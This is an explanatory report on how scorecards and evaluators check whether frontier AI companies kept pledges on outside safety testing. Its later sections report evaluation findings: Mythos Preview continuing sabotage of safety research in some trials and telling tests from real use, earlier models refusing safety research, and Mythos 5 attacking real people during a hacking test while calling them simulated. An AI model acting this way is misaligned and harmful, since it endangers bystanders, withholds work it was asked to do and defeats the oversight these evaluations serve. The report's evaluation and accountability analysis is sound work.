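The three companies that signed only the Seoul commitments average 0.62 points, about the same as the 0.67 average of the two that signed nothing. The four that signed both pledges average 2.07. With so few companies, this mainly shows that large American developers score well. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a company broke a promise, since DeepSeek failed without having made one.

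Panellists who agree on every fact can still give different grades. If a company deserves an A for external testing and a C for each of the other five parts of risk assessment, a panellist who weights all six equally would give it 2.33, a C+. One who counts external testing as half the grade would give it 3.0, a B. Wang and colleagues reported how often their two scorers agreed, so readers can judge how much the results depend on who did the scoring. Readers can't do this for the Future of Life Institute's grades because it publishes only averages and selected comments.

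The institute also admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are true. It uses more kinds of evidence than Wang and colleagues, who mostly excluded anything a company had not published itself. Its sources include press investigations and details companies gave in its survey that no system card had included. But nearly all its latest evidence on external testing comes from the companies.

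Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose format Wang and colleagues borrowed, grades only openness. The Future of Life Institute used Stanford's May 2024 results as one indicator of transparency in the first edition of its own index. A high score on Stanford's index means that a developer publishes a lot, which helps anyone checking a pledge but isn't evidence that outsiders tested a particular model.

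### Pledges that companies rewrote

In July 2026 the panel accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning pledges in their safety frameworks to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold. The panel said Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do, and OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements on similar grounds. It also said Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta retreated too.

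Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", a criticism also reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One panellist wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has served on the panel since the first edition, said that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

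The panel wants each company to treat the pause as binding whatever its rivals do, because if every company may relax its rules when a competitor does, all of them can end up relaxing together. A company could object that stopping alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause, but only if other leading developers stop too.

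A pause is different from external testing, and no company can rewrite the White House or Seoul text by itself. But a company can revise its own safety framework at any time, and signatories use these frameworks to turn the general promises from Seoul into specific ones, sometimes including outside review. Suppose Fernhill, the invented company, promises in its framework to release no model until outsiders have tested it for biological risks. A year later it adds "provided that our main competitors do the same". They don't, and Fernhill releases its next model without that testing. A scorer would find a clear breach of the original framework but none of the current one. For the result to be meaningful, the scorer has to state which version applies and record the change separately.

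The panel grades companies against its own standards rather than their promises, so a company can't raise its grade just by promising less. All four companies got better grades for their safety frameworks in 2026 than in 2024. Anthropic went from D+ to B-, OpenAI from D- to C+, Google DeepMind from D- to C, and Meta from F to C-. Some of the improvement is real, since Meta had no published framework in 2024 and the other three have since expanded theirs.

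But the institute also changed its measure. The first edition listed "conditional pauses" and "adherence" among eight indicators for safety frameworks. The 2026 edition has four broader indicators, based on the work of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and neither pausing nor adherence has its own heading. The letter grades therefore can't show how much the frameworks improved, or the retreat that worried the panel most.

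### Objections to the institute and its index

Axios points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several panellists share its worries. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, announced the 2026 results by saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute also chooses the panellists, the indicators and the evidence the panellists see. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could therefore test its models thoroughly and still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute or not answering its survey.

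In the first edition, companies that didn't engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency and communication domain. The two that answered it, xAI and Zhipu AI, received the highest scores in that domain, ahead of Anthropic. Other evidence also contributed to the scores, such as xAI's support for a Californian bill on AI safety.

These are good reasons to be wary of the overall letter grades. They matter less for the ranking, since a severe panel would probably lower every company's grades, and even less for the facts about external testing. The institute publishes its evidence sheets and survey answers, so a reader who distrusts the panel can ignore its grades and look up who tested GPT-5.5.

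Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. Its customers can download the model weights and add whatever safety controls they need, and it argued that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies. The argument has some force for external testing, because anyone can examine an open model for as long as they like, without a confidentiality agreement or a cap on queries. In 2024 the institute gave such access its own heading under risk assessment, where it listed the availability of Meta's weights. The 2026 edition has no such heading under risk assessment, although panellists can consider access for outside researchers under existential safety.

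However, Mistral didn't address testing before release in its statement in Axios. An outsider's warning could still stop a launch at that stage, but once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take them back. The institute found no public mention of external testing of Mistral Large 3 before its release.

Tegmark told Axios that the index was already influencing discussions inside the companies. As evidence that they care, he said that more than half had answered the latest survey, compared with little or no interest at first. In 2024 two of six companies gave substantial answers, three pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. In 2026 five of nine responded, but Anthropic answered only two of the seven questions on external testing and Meta three, so counting respondents overstates the rise in participation. The biggest gain was OpenAI,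 which answered all seven, and the biggest loss was xAI, which did not respond after doing so for every earlier edition.

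## Report cards on the Seoul commitments

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. That day the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, published an online report card called the Seoul Commitment Tracker. It announced the results on 19 February. Of the sixteen original signatories, Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge.

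These grades are based mostly on companies' documents. A company could score well by describing careful procedures that nobody had seen it follow, or fail because it lacked a document even though outsiders were testing its models.

### What the Midas Project graded

On its home page, the Midas Project describes the tracker as assessing "the five key components" of the pledge. These are probably paragraphs I to V, which make up the first of the pledge's three outcomes. In AGORA's copy of the text, companies promise in those paragraphs to:

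- assess the risks of their models, including before deployment
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable
- explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds
- decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches one
- keep investing in their ability to do the other four

If these are the five components, external testing hardly affects the grades. Outside evaluators appear only in the first component, and only "as appropriate". The promises to use external red-teaming, in the pledge's opening section, and to explain outsiders' role, in paragraph VIII, are outside the five components, so a company could ignore both and still get full marks.

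The announcement also focuses on what companies wrote. The Midas Project found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act on their own and models that deceive their developers. It did not mention who had tested any model.

The tracker's author warned readers not to "take the grades too seriously" and called them "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The warning is reasonable because Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their yes-or-no questions, and a single letter for a whole policy leaves much more room for personal judgment. The author also planned to update the grades as companies published or revised their policies,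 so the B- and the six Fs apply only to February 2025.

The Midas Project is a group that publicly presses companies to change their behaviour, which is a reason to check its judgments of quality. But anyone can verify whether a company published a framework.

### Ten published and ten fell short

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, gives a more favourable impression. By March 2025 it included ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. A reader could use this list to say that most signatories had complied, but could draw the opposite conclusion from the tracker.

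Both counts can be correct. A company with no framework can't have publicly fulfilled every component, so the six companies missing from METR's list must be among the ten that the Midas Project said fell short. The other four, including Meta and xAI, had published frameworks that lacked at least one component.

| Original signatories | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework with every component | 6 | 37.5% |
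| Published a framework that lacked at least one component | 4 | 25% |
| Published no framework | 6 | 37.5% |

The calculation assumes that the two organisations agreed on what counts as a framework. They may have disagreed about IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance, because METR did not count the summary. Six companies had no framework and six received Fs, so these are probably the same companies: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

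The pledge partly supports both ways of counting. Publishing a framework was the only task with a deadline, so a company that published one on time kept that part of the pledge. But signatories also agreed to use the framework to "demonstrate how they have achieved" the commitments, and a framework with no thresholds can't demonstrate that a company has set any. The Midas Project's count is therefore closer to the full promise, although it depends on one organisation's opinion of what each document lacks.

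The companies that missed the deadline had still not published policies by December 2025. METR counted twelve companies with published policies by then, or 60% of all twenty signatories. Ten were original signatories, the same number as before, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined the pledge later.

### One high grade and one low grade

A scorer can grade a company's policy by reading what it says it will do, but grading its conduct requires finding out what it did with a particular model. Policy and conduct can differ widely, as Anthropic and Zhipu show.

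Anthropic received its B- for a fairly specific policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company's earlier policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic also committed to pausing under certain conditions. A reader could check all this without knowing whether anyone outside the company had tested Claude.

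Early policies were much less specific about outside scrutiny. METR compared three, including Anthropic's, and found that they "express intentions to explore" oversight by third parties or boards, so a grader who gives credit for this wording is rewarding a plan to consider oversight.

A scorer would need evidence beyond the written policy to judge Anthropic's conduct. On its commitments page, Anthropic says it has worked with the British and American government institutes and METR on additional testing of its models, but it doesn't specify the models or the dates. This is Anthropic's own account, and the B- doesn't confirm it. The Midas Project could have given Anthropic the same grade even if all three had stopped testing Claude in January 2025, because the policy would still have read the same in February.

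Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no framework, so it almost certainly got one of the six Fs. But it had already told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested its model. If that was true, Zhipu had done some of the external testing that signatories had also promised. It could have raised its grade by writing a framework, without any more external testing.

The same problem affects other companies. The table below compares the February 2025 results with the outside testing that companies had reported by the end of 2024.

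| Company | Framework | Tracker result | Outside testing the company had reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | B-, the highest grade | British and American government institutes, METR |
| Meta | Published | At least one component missing | Unnamed experts |
| xAI | Draft | At least one component missing | Surge, Scale AI |
| Zhipu | None | Probably F | A NetEase company, independent experts |
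| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Probably F | An outside firm |

All five companies had reported some outside testing, but their grades ranged from the best to, probably, the worst. The kind of testing varied greatly, and testing by a government institute is much stronger evidence than testing by an unnamed expert, but readers can't tell from the grades which kind a company reported.

Policies are still worth grading, partly because a framework is public and two people can debate the wording of the same version. A framework was also the main thing companies promised at Seoul. If the policy is precise, later scorers can use it as a standard. For example, if a company writes that outside biologists will have four weeks with every major model before release, a scorer can ask for the dates after the next launch.

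Most frameworks don't offer that precision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide or tell whether it has kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score only 54%, though that is three times the median of about 18%. Because these practices are already in use, the finding weakens the argument that better policies are impractical.

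Some companies also wrote conditions into their frameworks. In its early 2025 framework, Meta promised security measures only so far as they were "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Its argument, a serious one, was that some safeguards do little for society if only one developer uses them. But the Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do, and a scorer has to decide whether a promise with such a condition still counts as a promise.

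### Asking companies whether they followed their frameworks

One way to assess companies' conduct as well as their policies is to ask each company whether it has put its framework into practice. The Future of Life Institute did this in November 2025 in *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which is part of the evidence for the index its panel grades.

| Company | Status of its framework |
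|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented |
| xAI | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Published, extent of implementation unclear |
| Meta | Published, extent of implementation unclear |

The top status required most of the specific policies, processes and safeguards in a framework to be in operation. The institute judged this from the company's survey response.

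In February 2025, xAI published an eight-page draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. The draft applied only to unspecified future models and did not explain how the company would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk. On 13 May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that xAI had missed the deadline, as the Midas Project had pointed out. The company finished the framework later that year, and by December METR no longer listed it as a draft.

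By November, xAI had the same status as Anthropic and a better one than OpenAI. It may have worked quickly, or it may have had less to implement, since most of a modest framework is easier to carry out than most of a demanding one. It may also have described its progress more generously than OpenAI did. The indicator can't distinguish these possibilities, and a company that admits its work is unfinished gets a lower status than one that doesn't admit it.

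The question is also too broad to measure external testing. A framework might contain twenty procedures, only one of which is outside review. A company that followed the other nineteen but skipped outside review could truthfully say it had implemented most of them.

### Grades for policies that have since changed

Several of the policies that the Midas Project graded have since changed. OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months after the tracker appeared. In his newsletter *AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman called the new version clearly better but "underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". Anthropic has also updated its policy, which had received a B-, and Williams and Freund call the update the policy's most significant yet.

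A company can revise its framework without breaking the pledge. The signatories said at Seoul that their approaches "may evolve", because the science was still developing, and promised to explain any changes publicly. A scorer can therefore treat a change as permitted if the company explained it and as a breach if it did not, regardless of how the change affects safety.

Paragraph IV sets a firmer limit by committing companies not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. This bears on the AI Safety Index panel's complaint, also reported by Axios, about weakened promises to pause. A company that reserves the right to continue past its own threshold because a competitor has done so seems to contradict paragraph IV. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could raise the threshold instead and keep developing the model without contradicting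 the text.

If an outside testing organisation had measured a model against a company's old threshold and could publish the result, the company would find it harder to hide that it had changed the threshold after the model reached it. Without that measurement, readers would see only that the policy had changed.

### AI Lab Watch

In AI Lab Watch, the scorecard he ran alongside the newsletter, Zach Stein-Perlman instead listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on what they were doing, whether or not they had promised it (Stein-Perlman, 2025). He grouped the criteria into categories and weighted both by their importance for safety and by how much the evidence reveals, so an important practice that leaves little public evidence could count for less than its importance alone would suggest.

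He launched a new version of the scorecard in May 2025. By July it covered seven companies, all Seoul signatories except DeepSeek. Two of its categories were sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, and planning in case dangerous capabilities appear soon.

| Company | Risk information sharing | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 0% |
| xAI | 28% | 0% |
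| Google DeepMind | 13% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 1% |
| Meta | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |

These two categories don't measure external testing directly, but they show how the ranking changes when a scorer considers more than a company's framework. Meta and Microsoft had published frameworks by then, but neither received any credit for sharing information about risks. DeepSeek, which had signed no commitments, scored the same as Meta. xAI scored close to OpenAI in the same category, two months after missing its own deadline for a finished policy.

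Stein-Perlman had doubts about the figures, writing on the site's front page, "I endorse the words more than the numbers." He added that the criteria were not exhaustive and that some important things were hard to measure. He also said he worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A critic of an earlier version objected that it seemed to penalise companies for releasing their models openly, and Mistral later made a similar complaint about the AI Safety Index.

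In June 2025, Stein-Perlman also questioned the companies' evidence in a post titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". If he is right, a scorer who confirms that a test took place must also check whether its results justify the company's conclusions. None of the Seoul report cards attempts this for external tests.

In September 2025 he stopped maintaining the site, though he left open the possibility of returning to it or handing it to someone else.

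## Evidence from the evaluators themselves

Most of the scores described so far depend on what companies say about their own testing. The testers also publish reports, which can confirm that a company gave them a model to test. Readers can also use some of these reports to check whether the company acted on the findings.

### How often companies responded to findings

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for signs that companies had acted on problems outsiders found. They extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

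The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The response had to be proportionate to the risk, and the company had to have documented it publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding.

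The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure is based on the public record, so companies may have fixed more than it suggests. Suppose security researchers publish a report on how they got Fernhill's Fern 3 to write malicious software. A week later Fernhill adds a filter, but describes it in the release notes only as "safety improvements". This would not count as a response under the study's definition, because Fernhill didn't credit the finding. Companies also had only about three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out in November.

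The sample includes only published findings, but testing before a release, the main subject of the pledges, often happens under a confidentiality agreement. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they act on confidential findings, so the figure could be too high or too low. Many published reports also come from academics, who can test a model after its release without the developer's help. The study is therefore better evidence of how companies respond to criticism than of whether they arranged the testing they promised.

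Casper and his colleagues cautiously conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently. They compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend borrowing those fields' formal rules on access, response and follow-up.

### Claude Mythos Preview from both sides

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners for defensive work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House pledge covers "major public releases", so Anthropic arguably owed no outside testing for this model. It still reported a good deal of outside testing, so the release is a useful case for checking a developer's account against the testers' own.

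Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that outside groups, "including government organizations", tested it for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. It names METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, as pre-release testers. It also names Andon Labs, which ran the model in a simulated vending-machine business. But the sections on hacking and misalignment, which describe further outside tests at length, identify the testers only as "additional external partners".

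One of those partners was very probably the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Neither account refers to the other, but they have a lot in common:

- Anthropic reports that the model was the first to complete a private simulation of an attack on a corporate network. AISI reports the same of its 32-step simulation, "The Last Ones", which the model completed in three of ten attempts.
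- Both report that it failed a second simulation, set in the kind of computer system that runs industrial equipment.
- Both note that its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.
- Anthropic's passage on these tests contains the British spelling "defences", although the company normally writes American English.

According to Anthropic's card, the corporate attack would take an expert more than 10 hours, while AISI's estimate is 20. These figures are compatible, but two accounts of the same test would normally use the same estimate. AISI may have revised its estimate, or the card may describe a different simulation.

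The evidence that AISI was involved in the misalignment tests is weaker. The unnamed testers checked whether Mythos Preview would sabotage research on AI safety, and whether it could tell a test from real use. UK AISI (2026) had run very similar tests on four earlier models and found that two of them often refused to help with safety research. According to Anthropic's card, the testers of Mythos Preview added a check for refusals after noticing them in previous models. This is consistent with AISI being the tester, but its report does not cover Mythos Preview.

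METR's involvement is easier to confirm because Anthropic named it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of tasks the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take human experts. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model with a time horizon above 16 hours, where METR considers its own measurements unreliable. METR evaluated an early version in March, before the announcement, which also supports Anthropic's claim about timing.

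| Subject | Anthropic's account | Evaluators' own publications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's testing | Before release | Time horizon above 16 hours, measured in March | Match |
| Corporate network attack | First model to complete it, tester unnamed | AISI: completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Probable match |
| Industrial system attack | Not completed | AISI: not completed, stuck on ordinary IT steps | Probable match |
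| Expert-level hacking puzzles | Puzzles mentioned, no score | AISI: 73% solved | Score from AISI only |
| Escaping a secure test environment | Exploited known flaws, found no new ones in a well-configured system | Not in AISI's account | Anthropic only |
| Sabotage of safety research | None unprompted | AISI: similar tests, earlier models only | Anthropic only |
| An unpublished AI research task | 4 of 5 key insights rediscovered, tester unnamed | None | Anthropic only |
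| AISI's dates, length of access and right to publish | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |

AISI also does not say which version of the model it tested. According to the card, the hacking tests used "an early snapshot", a copy saved partway through training. Andon Labs also had an earlier version, and Anthropic says it regrets that it could not give the firm the final one. Anthropic does disclose that the misalignment testers could read the model's full chain of thought, and that those who set the AI research task had too little time to run many experiments.

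METR published other work on Anthropic that year, which a scorer could easily count by mistake. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, but states that it does not apply to Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so METR may well have studied it for that report, but the dates alone don't prove it.

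An outside evaluator's report can also lead a developer to correct its own summary of the findings. The day after publishing the card, Anthropic revised its description of Eleos AI Research's findings on the model's welfare to match the latest version of the group's report.

It is harder to tell whether the outside tests changed anything. Testers gave the model research tasks in which it appeared to have already begun a small act of sabotage, to see whether it would continue. One version continued in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't say whether it retrained the model because of what the testers found, and it says it decided to restrict access because of its own testing. Under the Belfer study's definition, neither the lower rate nor the restriction would count as a response to an outside finding.

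### When the developer names nobody

A scorer had much less evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google didn't name its outside testers for five months. During that time, nobody could look up the testers' reports or ask them whether Google's account was right. The Mythos Preview card named METR, so a reader could find METR's measurement. The unnamed hacking tests have a probable match only because AISI chose to publish so much detail.

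Google's practice is common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and explain little about their methods. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and found that the companies had run 68% themselves. Outsiders ran the other 166 or so, about two per card, and the same few evaluators appear repeatedly.

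A developer may have a good reason not to name an external tester. A government agency might not want to reveal which models it can test, and an evaluator might fear that a mention in a launch document would look like an endorsement. But the developer can say that the tester asked for anonymity, and the tester can still publish a report. If the tester is unnamed and there is no report, a scorer's only evidence of the testing is the developer's own statement.

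### Time, money and control of access

Even a full report from a named evaluator is limited by the terms on which the developer allowed the test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model's biology capabilities before its public release, but received four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Because it had so little time, SecureBio reduced the scope of its work.

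OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, had access for at most two to three weeks. This can be consistent with SecureBio's account, since the survey asked for the longest access and SecureBio reported its own. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, saying they "can almost dictate terms".

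A developer can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision caused concern at AISI and elsewhere in the British government. A scorer who had seen AISI's detailed results for Mythos Preview five months earlier might reasonably have assumed that AISI would continue to get access.

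Confidentiality affects what evaluators can publish about their tests. For its risk report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it released, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary on a link-sharing site. METR stated publicly that, except where the report says otherwise, it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. This gives readers an assurance from outside the company about text they can't see. Anthropic similarly promised to show the redacted passages of its risk update on Mythos Preview to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate.

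METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access to models and the computing power to run them. NPR quotes METR's admission that these benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some other organisations that help evaluate their models.

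Avoiding such ties altogether would be difficult. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. Universities and government agencies can do some of the work, but they also need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

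The developer usually chooses who tests its model before release, so it can stop inviting an evaluator whose reports it dislikes, even one that takes no money. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but a smaller one for checking whether testing happened, because even a friendly evaluator with only four days of access can reliably confirm that the developer let it in.

### Whether weak testing keeps a promise

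OpenAI could argue that SecureBio's four days count towards its pledges, because a specialist with prepared questions can learn something useful in that time and the governments could have specified a longer period in the text. Critics can reply that four days hardly amount to the "detailed" regime in the White House pledge. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time can make an evaluation less rigorous and its results less trustworthy. Casper, from the Belfer study, is a co-author.

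A short test proves more when it finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. If testers get a model to complete a network attack on their second day, they have shown that it can do so. Four days of failed attempts show much less, because a determined criminal can keep trying for a year. For this reason, Anthropic's card treats the outside hacking results for Mythos Preview as a lower bound. A scorer should therefore want much more detail about time and access when a company cites an outside test as reassurance.

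The testers who found no unprompted sabotage by Mythos Preview also urged caution about that result. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and Mythos Preview could often tell tests from real use when asked. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that evaluators often learn little from tests about a model outside the settings tested. But he thinks they now have fairly strong evidence that current systems are not pursuing long-term goals of their own.

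Companies have a fair argument for keeping some results secret, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a dangerous virus would also help the next person who tried. But companies can often publish the outcome without the method. AISI did this for Mythos Preview when it published success rates and the number of steps the model completed, but no instructions for an attack. If a company withholds even the outcome, this argument doesn't excuse it from the White House promise to report results.

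Cases where a finding leads to no change are harder to judge. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says outside assessments "may help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims". If the purpose is confirmation, a test that changes nothing has still served that purpose. A finding can also be a false alarm, or concern a risk that existing safeguards already cover. *Audit Cards* (2025) sets a stricter standard, arguing that audits can serve their purpose only if they are technically rigorous and feed into decisions. A test whose results nobody uses would fail the second condition.

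The pledges support the Forum's position on testing and partly support the critics' position on what companies must do with the results. A company that lets outsiders test a model and ignores their findings has still done external red-teaming. But if outsiders find that a model exceeds one of the company's own risk thresholds and the company releases it unchanged, it has broken its Seoul commitments. A scorer therefore needs to record the test and the company's response separately, and would need the evaluator's results to score the response.

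### Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests

In July 2026 Anthropic temporarily stopped external cyber evaluations of its models, according to its August post on its alignment and security work. UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026) describes an incident from the same month that shows a reason for caution. During one of the institute's own hacking evaluations, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the targets rely on. The model's output wrongly described these people as simulated.

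Marking the halt as a breach would punish a company for stopping tests that might hurt strangers, and it would give developers a reason to continue unsafe tests to protect their scores. But a company could also suspend outside testing for a bad reason, such as an approaching launch. Stopping the tests is also not the only possible remedy, since AISI responded to the July incident by improving the security and monitoring of its evaluations.

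In the White House pledge, companies promised testing for major public releases, so a halt in external cyber testing does not break the pledge if there is no such release during it. For any model released during or soon after the halt, the scorer should check whether outsiders had tested its hacking abilities and when they finished. If no outsiders had tested them, the model should get no credit for external cyber testing, and the scorer can note the reason beside the score.

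Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the obvious models to check because they came out within weeks of the halt. Anthropic says they have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it has released. It cites METR's findings to support its view that the models' ability to speed up AI research poses little risk, but the White House pledge lists cyber capabilities as a separate area. Because AISI was excluded from testing Mythos 5.1 before release, a scorer would need to find another outside organisation that had tested hacking.

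The incidents led Anthropic to raise its published estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking evaluations. The change would not count as a response in the Belfer study, which looks for mitigations, but it is evidence that the results reached the people who write the risk reports.

### Embedded evaluators, auditors and a state law

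Newer arrangements could give scorers more independent evidence. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside the company as embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants a similar arrangement. An embedded evaluator could record which outsiders tested each model, which version they had and when they started, without waiting for the developer to report it in a system card.

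Accenture is an awkward choice for this role because, as NPR points out, it also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other businesses, and neither firm addressed the possible conflict in its press release. Evaluators with deeper access also see more trade secrets, so they usually face tighter rules on what they may say. If Accenture can report only to Anthropic, the public will get another account of outside scrutiny written by Anthropic.

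On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The word "or" could matter a great deal, because an auditor may read a company's records without testing a model. METR relied mostly on records when it reviewed Amazon's tests of Nova 2.0 Lite.

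*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends that kind of review. It argues that third parties should probably generate only a small part of the facts in a risk assessment, with the company reporting the rest. It also argues that judging evidence and producing it take different skills, so one organisation need not do both. An auditor with access to contracts and logs could settle questions about the pledges that testers rarely answer in public, such as whether the developer cut their time short. But an auditor who sees only the evidence a company selects will miss whatever the company leaves out.

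When NPR reported on the Accenture partnership and the accord around the start of October, the work under both had yet to be done. NPR also reported that no law yet required developers to use third-party evaluators, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends doing so. Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028. How much this helps scorers will depend on what the auditors must check and publish. For Mythos Preview, a short public statement of which version each outsider tested, on what dates, and who had to approve their report would fill most of the gaps.
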